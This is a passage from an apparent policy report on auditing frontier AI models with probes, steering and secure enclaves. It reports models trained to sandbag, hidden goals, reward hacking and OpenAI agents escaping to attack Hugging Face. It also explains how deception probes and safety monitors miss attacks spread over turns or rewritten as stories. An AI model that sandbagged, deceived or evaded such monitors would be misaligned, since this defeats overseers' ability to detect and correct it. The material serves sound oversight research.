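Taylor and Bloom think their sandbaggers may have been harder to catch than real ones in some ways and easier in others. The red team trained the underperformance directly into the models, so the models never had to work out when or how to hold back. A real sandbagger might have to reason about this in writing, where a monitor could catch it. The models probably also had little sense that they were underperforming on purpose, which would leave less for questions and probes to detect. On the other hand, direct training may leave unusually strong traces in the activations, and a model with goals of its own might resist retraining better than these did.

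The game was also small. It had ten models, counting the trial, and a single blue team, so the researchers don't estimate detection rates. Both sandbaggers in the final game came from the same Llama model. The result is good evidence that skilled people with full access to the weights can badly misjudge which models are sandbagging, but much weaker evidence of how often they would.

### What a probe detects

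AISI's earlier experiments with probes had looked more promising. When researchers told a Llama model to do badly at hacking exercises, probes separated those attempts from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.74 for an AI model reading the transcripts. But only 17 attempts counted as sandbagging, and, as in Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection task, the probes could pick up traces of an instruction that the transcript-reading model never saw. The probes did worse when the researchers trained models to sandbag instead of telling them to.

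Probes can also learn to recognise particular words. *The Illusion of Intent* tested probes that detect malicious requests to AI agents. When the researchers removed the most telling words, AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. At that score, a probe given one malicious and one harmless request ranks the harmless one as more malicious over nine times in ten. A probe with no signal would score about 0.5, so these probes had learned something that produced wrong rankings once those words were gone.

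*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, shows how well a probe can detect deception from text alone. The researchers replayed transcripts of agents running on Google's Gemini through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that model's activations. The best probe detected falsified statements with an AUROC of 0.979, without using any information inside Gemini that was missing from the transcripts. This method is useful for monitoring agents, but it doesn't require access to Gemini's internals. Before attributing a probe's success to internal access, an auditor should check whether a probe on another model does as well when given the same text.

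No single probe works for every kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the system prompt used to build them accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of layer or training data. The best all-purpose probe raised AUROC by only 0.032 over the baseline. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results, which an auditor can't do. This fits the poor scores Goyal and colleagues found on unfamiliar lies. An auditor should decide which kind of deception to look for and then build a probe for it.

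More flexible probes may help. *Telling FIBS* (2026) found them highly effective at detecting models with a hidden goal, in a setting where earlier probes had failed. However, the forum post *linear vs non linear probes for interpretability* argues that success with a more complex probe is weaker evidence about the model, because the probe may be doing more of the computation itself. This matters to an auditor who intends to write that a model "represents" its actions as deceptive, but not to a company that just wants to catch bad behaviour.

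### How many alarms are right

Even a good probe will mostly raise false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose a probe catches 90% of deceptive transcripts and flags 1% of honest ones, and one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of 100,000 transcripts, 100 are deceptive, and the probe flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms are right, or about 8%. In general,

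share of alarms that are right = cd / (cd + f(1 − d))

where c is the share of deceptive transcripts the probe catches, f is the share of honest ones it flags, and d is the share of all transcripts that are deceptive. A probe that caught every deceptive transcript would raise the figure only from 8% to 9%. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

Such a probe is still useful for deciding what to read. One in 12 flagged transcripts is deceptive, compared with one in 1,000 overall. But at ten minutes each, reading all 1,089 flagged transcripts would take about 180 hours, more than the blue team had for the whole first phase.

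An auditor can't avoid the reading by counting alarms. In the example, a completely honest model would produce about 1,000 alarms and the deceptive one 1,089. If the true false-alarm rate were 1.1% instead of 1%, the honest model would produce 1,100, more than the deceptive one. To tell the two apart, the auditor would need to know this model's false-alarm rate very precisely, and Maple showed how much the choice of comparison text can affect that rate.

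Real probes can be much worse than this one. *AgentDecept* tested a probe for falsified statements. When set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs. At 1% it caught only 18.9%, so halving the false alarms cut detections by two-thirds. False alarms also accumulate over the many turns in a run. If each of 20 honest turns has an independent 2% chance of raising an alarm, about a third of honest runs will raise at least one.

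A fair comparison between tools should therefore hold the false-alarm rate equal. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) did this for monitors that look for harm in a model's internals, and concluded that faithful monitors of this kind work no better than the model's own behaviour.

### How evaluators choose

The evaluators' reports described so far, such as METR's on GPT-5.6 Sol and AISI's on its July incident, relied mostly on text. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three sources of evidence (fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits) and explains where each falls short. Anthropic makes the most use of model internals, but it also looks for confirmation from other evidence. Limited access explains part of the reliance on text, since outsiders can't choose a tool they aren't allowed to run. But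 the blue team relied on prompting even though it had the weights and a probe that worked on Cedar.

Benchmarks give evaluators some guidance. *AuditBench*, the broadest so far, shows that a tool can produce the right evidence without helping the auditor, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. In one case, a sparse autoencoder found directions about the format of competitive programming problems in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the AI agent running the audit asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. In another, the agent was given summaries from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool. It asked the model only about a third as many questions as it did without them, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. Evaluators should therefore test a tool with the people or agents who will use it.

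The benchmark is less useful for measuring false alarms. The agent makes ten guesses and succeeds if one is right, so the nine wrong guesses don't lower its score. Average success across the tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest, where most tools did worse than ordinary chat.

Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a January 2026 test of the company's whole pre-release audit, which is closer to what a regulator would want to know. Anthropic trained models to sabotage it and checked whether its auditors would notice. According to the title, such an audit "can catch an overt saboteur", but a covert saboteur would be a harder and more relevant test.

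Staff time also limits the choice of tools. The sandbagging game used 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 per model. AISI's three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 would give a team of two about 48 person-hours. The blue team didn't train sparse autoencoders because training them for each model would have taken too long. A probe is quick to build, but checking what it has learned can take longer.

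Evaluators often look for agreement between methods, which makes an alarm more reliable if the methods make unrelated mistakes. Suppose a second method with the same error rates examines the 1,089 flagged transcripts in the earlier example. It would flag 81 of the 90 deceptive ones and about 10 of the 999 honest ones, so 89% of the transcripts flagged by both would be deceptive. If it made the same mistakes as the first, the figure would stay at 8%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an Anthropic paper on blocking harmful requests, found that the errors of a probe and a separate AI classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers.

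But methods can agree and still be wrong. On the science test, three methods wrongly pointed to Baobab, an honest model: the transcripts looked suspicious to an AI reader, the probe responded to the model's phrasing, and the model's score rose after a single demonstration. The red team had designed Baobab to look suspicious, which made such a coincidence more likely, but ordinary models also have odd habits that could cause one.

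An evaluator also needs to know which signals the developer used in training. Taylor adds that any evidence kept out of training should be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the evidence the developer trains on. Keeping a signal out of training prevents the developer from degrading it but doesn't make it accurate. The red team's rule against training on probes imitated withholding a signal in this way, and the probes still failed on the team's quirks.

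Finally, someone else should be able to repeat the result. Taylor and colleagues published their models, code and selected transcripts, so anyone can try a new probe on Cedar. With a closed model, a second team would need the same version of the model, the probe, the threshold and the comparison text. Repetition is especially important when the first result comes from someone with a product to sell. For example, Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reports in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) a clear internal signal when models cheat to get a high score, and probes that detect it.

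### Probes in everyday use

The best evidence that probes are useful comes from developers' production systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It compares a plain linear probe, an improved probe, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt.

| | Plain linear probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
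|---|---|---|---|
| Flags ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Misses short attacks | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Misses attacks in very long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Misses attacks spread over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Misses attacks rewritten as stories | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The plain probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a short attack hidden in hundreds of thousands of words of harmless code hardly changes the result. The improved probe averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest value. This solves the problem of length, but the probe still misses 3% to 42% of attacks, depending on the kind, so an auditor who quoted a single accuracy figure would mislead readers.

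Kramár and colleagues accept that the probe will sometimes be wrong. Because attacks are rare, they set its threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They also tested a system in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes the rest, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combined system made fewer errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of error are wide.

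Anthropic built a similar probe for Claude Sonnet 4 and set it to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. It was almost as hard to evade as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did. As with Google's probe, a false-alarm rate measured on general traffic may not hold for the topics an auditor cares about.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company checks its own models for misbehaviour in four layers, starting with activation probes, followed by an AI reviewer, an AI investigator and automated checks against other records. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* explains that OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms. Google made the opposite choice for its probe, whose false alarms can inconvenience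 a customer, whereas OpenAI's go to an AI reviewer.

False alarms that get past the reviewers are more disruptive. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious security breach within 30 minutes. In August, an earlier version of the system added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitored.

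OpenAI is still testing whether the probes detect unknown kinds of misalignment, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity the probes don't flag. This lets it estimate what the probes miss, because each problem the reviewer finds in the sample represents about 20 in all the unflagged activity. OpenAI sends its frontier training runs and internal coding traffic straight to the reviewer, without using the probes. In a replay of July's attack on the AI company Hugging Face, the full system raised an alert about 30 minutes after OpenAI's agents had escaped. This is encouraging for the full system but doesn't measure how well the probes work, and Diario TI notes that nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of the replay.

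An auditor who publishes a finding has none of these protections. Developers see a steady stream of alarms, learn which were false and adjust the threshold. An auditor usually examines one model once and may never find out whether the verdict was right. The cost of a mistake is different too. If p is the probability that an alarm is right, acting on it makes sense when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

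Suppose missing a real problem is 1,000 times as bad as reviewing a harmless transcript. The reviewer should look at any transcript with more than about a 0.1% chance of being a problem, and the 8% from the earlier example is well above that. If a false public accusation is as bad as a miss, the auditor needs a more than 50% chance that the problem is real before making the accusation. A probe that is good enough for OpenAI's first layer can therefore be far too weak to support a claim in an audit report.

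### What would justify relying on a tool

A tool used only to find leads needs little validation. Auditors need to show only that following its leads uncovers more problems per hour than reading random transcripts or running the model more.

Before publishing an accusation based on a probe's alarm, an auditor needs to know that the probe's false-alarm rate is very low. In the earlier example, alarms would be right at least half the time only if the probe flagged no more than about 0.09% of honest transcripts. To be 95% sure of that, an auditor would need to test it on about 3,300 honest transcripts without a single false alarm. These should come from the model under audit, or a closely related one, and include harmless oddities like Baobab's. The auditor should fix the threshold before seeing any results, compare the probe with a reader who has only the text, and then look for evidence that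 doesn't depend on the probe. For example, the accusation is much stronger if a steering experiment changes the suspected behaviour and steering in random directions doesn't.

Clearing a model is harder, because the auditor must show that the tool would have caught the flaw if it were there. To be 95% sure that a tool catches at least 90% of flaws of some kind, an auditor would have to test it on 29 different examples, and the tool would have to catch them all. If it missed any, the auditor would need more examples. The examples should include models that conceal the flaw well and recognise tests, and the auditor should repeat the exercise when the developer retrains the model, since the probe may no longer work. The final sandbagging game had two sandbaggers, and *AuditBench* has 14 hidden behaviours, most of them unrelated to one another. Neither has enough examples to justify concluding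 that a frontier model has no hidden flaw when the tools find none.

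## Whether access can be given without exposing the model

An auditor needs activations from a closed model to measure how often a probe gives false alarms on it, and developers worry that providing them would expose other information about the model. The risk depends on the kind of access. People use "white-box access" both for receiving a probe score from the developer's servers and for holding a copy of the weights, which exposes far more of the model.

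### Four risks

Losing the weights would do the most damage, because a thief could run the model at once and strip out its safeguards. The weights can leak when an auditor holds the files or can reach a machine that stores them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a 2026 study by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert for the British defence think tank RUSI, cites the example of Meta's LLaMA. Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers in 2023, and the whole model ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Even black-box access carries some risk of theft, since a rival can train an imitation on the model's answers.

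An auditor who only reads activations never touches the weight files, but raw activations can still give away part of their contents. Many steps inside a language model multiply an activation h by a fixed grid of weights W:

y = Wh

A model's last step multiplies the final activation, h, by a matrix of weights, W, to produce y, a score for every possible next token. If h has 10,000 entries, an auditor who sees both h and y for 10,000 sufficiently varied tokens, or about 7,500 words of text, can solve for W by ordinary algebra, apart from rounding error. An interface that released both the final activations and all the scores would therefore reveal the weights of that step. The rest of the model would be safer, because most layers do something more complicated and the interface need not release their inputs and outputs.

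Raw activations also reveal some facts about the architecture and, if they were recorded during real conversations, about users. Training methods leak mainly through datasets, source code and conversations with staff.

Access can also outlast the evaluation if a developer forgets to close an account, or reach the wrong people if someone steals a password. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day the model's limited release began.

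Hurel and colleagues rated how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. These are some of their ratings, with a dash where they considered the combination not applicable:

| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Reconstruction of its methods | Accidental exposure | Access that persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | High | – |
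| Altering internals | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | High | High | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

The ratings rest largely on expert judgement, and the study calls them indicative. They also combine kinds of access that an auditor could receive separately. "Reading internals" covers both weights and activations, and its high rating for theft reflects the risk that someone copies the weights or the architecture. "Altering internals" covers both steering, which has no effect once the evaluator stops applying it, and fine-tuning, which can leave a backdoor in the model. A developer could therefore accept every rating in the table and still consider probe scores fairly safe to release.

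### Granting and revoking access

The RUSI study draws on individual consultations and three online workshops held between October and December 2025. In all, 39 experts took part, including engineers, evaluators, security specialists and staff of frontier developers. Google supported the project, which covered closed models but not government evaluators.

Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to frontier models. Developers make access decisions ad hoc, security expectations are inconsistent, and agreements describe the same access in different words. Developers and evaluators also lack agreed practices for granting, securing, monitoring and revoking access. Revocation is hardest when an evaluator has had access to the computing infrastructure, because intruders there are the most difficult to detect and remove.

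The study recommends checking an evaluator's own security before granting access. Credentials should then expire automatically, contracts should set an end date, and both sides should look for dormant accounts. More broadly, it wants developers, evaluators and policymakers to:

- agree on common terms for levels of access, such as AL1 to AL3, and match the level to the purpose of each evaluation;
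- develop shared security practices, including procedures for reporting breaches and dangerous discoveries;
- share information about incidents and revise the risk ratings as evidence comes in.

Most of the controls are ordinary cybersecurity measures that developers could adopt now. They would do little to stop an auditor from copying the weights while their access is valid, so security also depends on how the access is designed.

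### On-site work

In the simplest design, auditors work on the developer's premises and devices, as METR staff do at Anthropic. The developer can log every session, block file transfers and take the devices back at the end. It can also let auditors use its own research tools. But auditors still remember what they saw after they leave, and the developer may be able to see their tests.

Evaluators, like developers, have secrets to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly. If test questions leak into a developer's training data, even by accident, the test loses much of its value.

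### Interfaces that return scores

An interface can release much less than an auditor would see on site. For probing, the developer runs the model and the probe and sends the auditor only the scores. For steering, the auditor picks an approved direction and receives the model's new answers. Apollo Research and AVERI have asked for steerable endpoints of this kind.

The difference in the amount of data is enormous. A model with 744 billion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 744 gigabytes. Suppose an auditor tests it on 1,000 transcripts of 10,000 tokens:

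| What the interface releases | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| One score per transcript, at one byte each | 1 kilobyte |
| One score per token, at one byte each | 10 megabytes |
| Raw activations from one layer, with 10,000 two-byte entries per token | 200 gigabytes |

A model's weights are far too large to smuggle out in a kilobyte, so limiting the size of what leaves an audit to that amount protects them. The limit does much less to protect small secrets, such as the number of layers in the model, which fits in a single byte.

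An auditor could also misuse scores to rebuild the activations. If the interface accepts any probe, the auditor can submit one that reads only the first entry of each activation, then one that reads only the second, and so on. After 10,000 probes, they have all 10,000 entries. The developer therefore needs to limit the number of probes, round the scores and check what each probe does.

Restrictions can also make the audit worse. In the sandbagging game, the blue team could trace high probe scores to the models' odd phrasing because it could see a score for each token. With only an average score for each transcript, it would have had much more trouble finding this cause. An interface should therefore return a score for every token, at least on the auditor's own prompts.

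### Secure enclaves

With a simple interface, the developer controls the machine, so it can read the auditor's tests and change the results. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer, encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read what is inside. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how two parties who don't trust each other can share an enclave.

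The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign statements about itself. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each layer of software that loads. The signed list of fingerprints is called an attestation. Each party checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it agreed to. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the encrypted tests, only after these checks succeed. Both must approve the code before it runs.

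An auditor learns little from a fingerprint without knowing what software it belongs to. Ideally the software is public, so that anyone can rebuild it and get the same fingerprint. The code that runs a developer's models is often secret, so Trask and colleagues let developers hide parts of it. The hidden parts may call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

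An early trial by UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and five rows of biology questions. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the evaluation took under two hours once everything was in the enclave. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a much more realistic pilot on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed model. AVERI tested it with unreleased prompts about subjects such as weapons and self-harm, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private set.

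The pilot tested the model's answers, not its activations, and used a single GPU. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that it had other shortcomings. Removing all of Google's proprietary functions would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. An enclave is secure only if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude against its users, and in the pilot the cloud provider was also the developer under test.

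ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, warns that confidential computing, the general name for this technology, has inherent security limits, is very difficult to use securely and lacks mature software. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also describes a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems, though it notes that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring the technology into production. Google's own AI chips did not support confidential computing in October 2025, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. A developer that runs its model on chips without this support would have to move it to other chips for the audit.

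### Combining an enclave with an interface

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a design specifically for giving auditors evidence from a model's internals. The model runs in an enclave, and a controlled release process limits how much information can leave it. A standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" gives the auditor the results of internal analysis without revealing the weights.

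The paper presents a formal threat model (who might attack the system and how) and analyses the risks that remain. This analysis of the design can show what protection to expect if the components work as specified, but not whether they do. The design is meant to limit, not eliminate, what an auditor can extract, and it depends on the security of the hardware. The paper also describes three ways to deploy the system that distribute trust differently, in the hope that more developers will accept one.

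It concludes that the confidential-computing layer is ready for production, but that the interface still needs implementation and testing. ANSSI's assessment of the confidential-computing layer is less optimistic. The Gemini pilot supports a position between the two, since the hardware worked but legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a run of the whole design on a closed frontier model. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a similar design by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, that lets auditors record activations, steer the model and compute gradients. In the closest test, Pour Demain ran vllm-lens, UK AISI's software for reading activations, in an enclave on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters.

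The test shows that such tools can work in an enclave on a very large model. But it used GLM-5.1, an open model that anyone can download, so it doesn't show that the enclave can protect a developer's secrets from an auditor. McCann-Sayles and Verma also have a commercial interest, since their company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclave platform.

### One query, from request to result

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a closed model recognises tests without writing that it does. With an enclave and a restricted interface, the query might go like this:

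1. The auditor asks to run a probe for evaluation awareness on 1,000 test transcripts and 1,000 transcripts that resemble ordinary use. The request specifies the model version, the layer, the kind of examples for training the probe, the alarm threshold and the scores the auditor wants back.
2. The developer supplies a mock model with the same interface, and the auditor debugs the code on it.
3. The developer reads the code and checks, for instance, that it doesn't copy out single entries of the activations. Both sides approve it.
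4. The enclave starts, and both sides check the attestation. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the encrypted transcripts and training examples.
5. The interface runs the model on the training examples, fits the probe to the activations and applies it to the 2,000 transcripts. The activations and the probe's weightings stay inside.
6. The release process checks that the output contains only the agreed scores, to the agreed precision, and blocks anything else.
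7. The auditor receives the scores, with a signature that ties them to the model, the code and the transcripts. The enclave shuts down and destroys its keys.

Suppose the probe flags 160 of the test transcripts and 20 of the others. The auditor could then ask for a second run in which the interface subtracts the probe's direction from the activations and releases the model's new answers. The developer would not have to reveal the direction. If the model behaves worse in this run, but not when steered in random directions, its good behaviour probably depended partly on recognising the tests.

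One round would rarely be enough, because the auditor might find that the probe responds to something irrelevant and need to change the training examples and try again. If the developer took a week to approve each version, an auditor with 20 business days would get about four attempts. The two sides could save time by approving a type of query in advance, such as up to 50 probes that the interface trains on labelled text.

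### The engineering burden

Software that runs large models quickly tends to make their activations hard to reach. vLLM, a program for serving language models, normally records the sequence of GPU operations that produces a token and replays the recording for each new one. vllm-lens relies on small pieces of code that copy out the activations as each layer runs, and a replay skips that code. The auditor therefore has to turn the recording off, which slows the model down. McCann-Sayles and Verma give these times for one model:

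| Set-up | Without an enclave | With an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary serving | 0.445 seconds | 0.494 seconds |
| Recording turned off | 1.589 seconds | 2.114 seconds |
| Recording turned off, with vllm-lens | 1.567 seconds | 2.168 seconds |

They report that the enclave adds 38% to the time of a run with vllm-lens, or 33% on GLM-5.1. Those figures exclude the slowdown from vllm-lens itself. Running vllm-lens in an enclave takes 4.9 times as long as ordinary serving. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2026) gives a lower figure of 5–7% for ordinary inference on a model with 744 billion parameters, without tools that read activations.

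A fivefold slowdown is tolerable for an audit of a few thousand transcripts, and better engineering could avoid much of it. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) puts the copying step inside the recording, so every replay repeats it, and blocks the model's answer if the step didn't run.

Large models also run across many chips, while many interpretability tools are built for only one. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) redesigns two common methods to work across several GPUs, on models of up to 70 billion parameters. Pour Demain's test used eight GPUs and a model ten times that size. Models with trillions of parameters may need several machines, and Trask and colleagues have not yet extended their enclaves across more than one.

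Auditors must also rebuild most of their tools for each model, because a probe fitted to one model's activations doesn't work on another's. Refitting a probe is quick, but tools that turn activations into words take more work to rebuild. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia et al., 2026) studies lenses, which translate an activation from partway through the model into a provisional guess at the next token. For activations with 10,000 entries, a standard trained lens has about 100 million parameters per layer, and the paper's smaller version cuts that number by up to 98.4%.

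A natural language autoencoder takes far more work to build. The developer may already have one and could offer it through the interface. That would save the auditor a great deal of work, but the auditor would then depend on a tool that the developer built and trained.

### Whether auditors can trust the readings

Critics of restricted interfaces object that the auditor has to trust whatever the developer sends. A dishonest developer could test a safer version of the model, run a different probe or invent the scores. It could also send real activations from the wrong input, as in Goyal and colleagues' substitution experiment.

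An enclave answers much of this objection, because its signature shows which weights and software produced the result. But if some of the software is secret, as in the Gemini pilot, the signature proves only that code the auditor hasn't read was running. This is a bigger problem for white-box audits than for tests of the model's answers, because an auditor can check answers against the public service but has no independent source of activations.

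The auditor also needs to know that the model in the enclave is the one the public uses. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a public registry of signed results, so that users can check whether the model they are using passed. A simpler but weaker check is to send the same prompts to the enclave and the public service and compare the answers.

Without an enclave, auditors could use spot checks. The developer would hand over a fingerprint of all its records before learning which ones will be checked, so it couldn't change them later. A party that both sides trust would then rerun a random sample. If the developer had falsified 5% of the scores, 59 checks would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that reruns computations in this way, using existing AI hardware and keeping confidential data inside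 the facility.

Reruns don't always match exactly, because differences in how GPUs do the arithmetic can change the activations slightly. The auditor therefore has to allow a margin of error, and a developer could hide small changes within it, though these would matter only for scores close to the threshold.

Auditors could also plant transcripts whose scores they can predict, such as one that tells the model it is taking a test, or submit the same transcript twice. A developer who can read the transcripts could spot these and fake the expected scores, which is another reason to keep the transcripts secret. Researchers are also working on zero-knowledge proofs, a topic of *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which prove that someone did a computation correctly without revealing the private data behind it.

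These methods can establish that the score came from running the agreed probe on the agreed model, but not that the probe detects evaluation awareness. A score with a valid signature can still be misleading, so the auditor also has to validate the probe.

### A trial with attackers on both sides

In the trials so far, both sides wanted the system to work. To settle whether auditors can get access without exposing the model, a developer would have to put a closed frontier model in an enclave, let auditors use probes and steering through the interface, and invite people to attack it.

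One team would play dishonest auditors. With the same access and time as in a real audit, it would try to work out the weights, the architecture, the training methods and the contents of planted user conversations. The developer knows the right answers, so it could measure how much leaked. Another team would play a dishonest developer. In some runs it would swap the model, alter the activations or forge the scores, and the auditors would have to say which runs they believed.

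The trial should also measure how much the restrictions hinder auditors. The developer could plant flaws in some versions of the model and give those versions to two groups of auditors, one working through the interface and one on site with full access. If the first group found far fewer flaws, the interface would be protecting the model but weakening the audit. After the trial, the developer would revoke all access, and an outside security team would try to get back in with the old credentials.

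If the dishonest auditors learned little of value, the honest ones caught most of the forgeries, and both groups found similar numbers of flaws, developers would have a weak security case for withholding this kind of access. If the architecture were the only thing that leaked, they would have to argue that keeping it secret matters more than the audit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what anyone has implemented. The conference paper proposes a pilot facility to help close this gap. In Brussels in November 2026, OpenMined and Pour Demain presented a proposal for a European pilot, with staff of the EU's AI Office on the panel.

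## Whether outside auditors have the access, skill and independence to do it

That European pilot is still a proposal. Meanwhile, evaluators have begun to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, where company laptops and contracts take the place of an enclave. Both companies promised such arrangements in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and made the first agreements that autumn. Only OpenAI's agreement with the interpretability company Goodfire openly covers a model's internals, but Goodfire's work resembles an audit less than the other evaluators' work does.

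### Earlier work at OpenAI

METR had already worked at OpenAI twice that summer with Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. One job was the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three researchers first had two days at OpenAI's offices and were then invited back twice, for a total of six days, or at most 18 person-days. Goyal and colleagues add that the team had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact anything not already public.

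The ban on queries probably limited the team more than the short time did. Without access to the model, the team could not ask it follow-up questions or replay the attack with the facts changed, as AISI did after its own incident, let alone record activations.

The other job was a pilot review, from 21 July to 11 August, of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. Both had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

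METR had published more about redactions earlier in the year, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Evaluators who can't disclose redactions can't give readers that assurance themselves. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

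### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October, along with a plan for three tiers of access. According to Reuters, evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may dispute in public. Those in the third have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

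SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will then consider giving SecureBio more access. METR is the only organization in the third tier so far, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

METR's six staff have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic cannot veto them but can make narrow redactions, which METR may dispute.

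Accounts of the agreement differ on whether METR can see Anthropic's model architecture, which matters for white-box work. Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR. UA.News reports instead that Anthropic may remove these from METR's publications, and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* narrows the architecture item to "certain model architecture details". If METR can see the architecture but not publish it, Anthropic has no obvious reason to withhold raw activations from METR's staff.

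None of the three accounts mentions activations, weights or steering. Access like that of the risk assessment teams could include the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic uses in its own evaluations, but the accounts do not show whether METR can study Claude's internals at all.

On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. As a result, readers have to take much of METR's estimate on trust. METR could still publish the estimate and disclose the redactions, which it could not have done on its own authority under the terms of the summer pilot at OpenAI.

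### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four agreements, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length. *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* (UA.News) adds details of Apollo's access, and *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* (IT之家, a Chinese technology news site) adds details of Goodfire's access.

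| Assessor | What it examines | Duration | What OpenAI provides | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it | Four months, with six staff | Code, training data and results; monitoring records; queries to selected models and checkpoints; approved staff | Two reports, with redactions whose effect Apollo can explain |
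| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Not stated | Samples from checkpoints; transcripts from the run; monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
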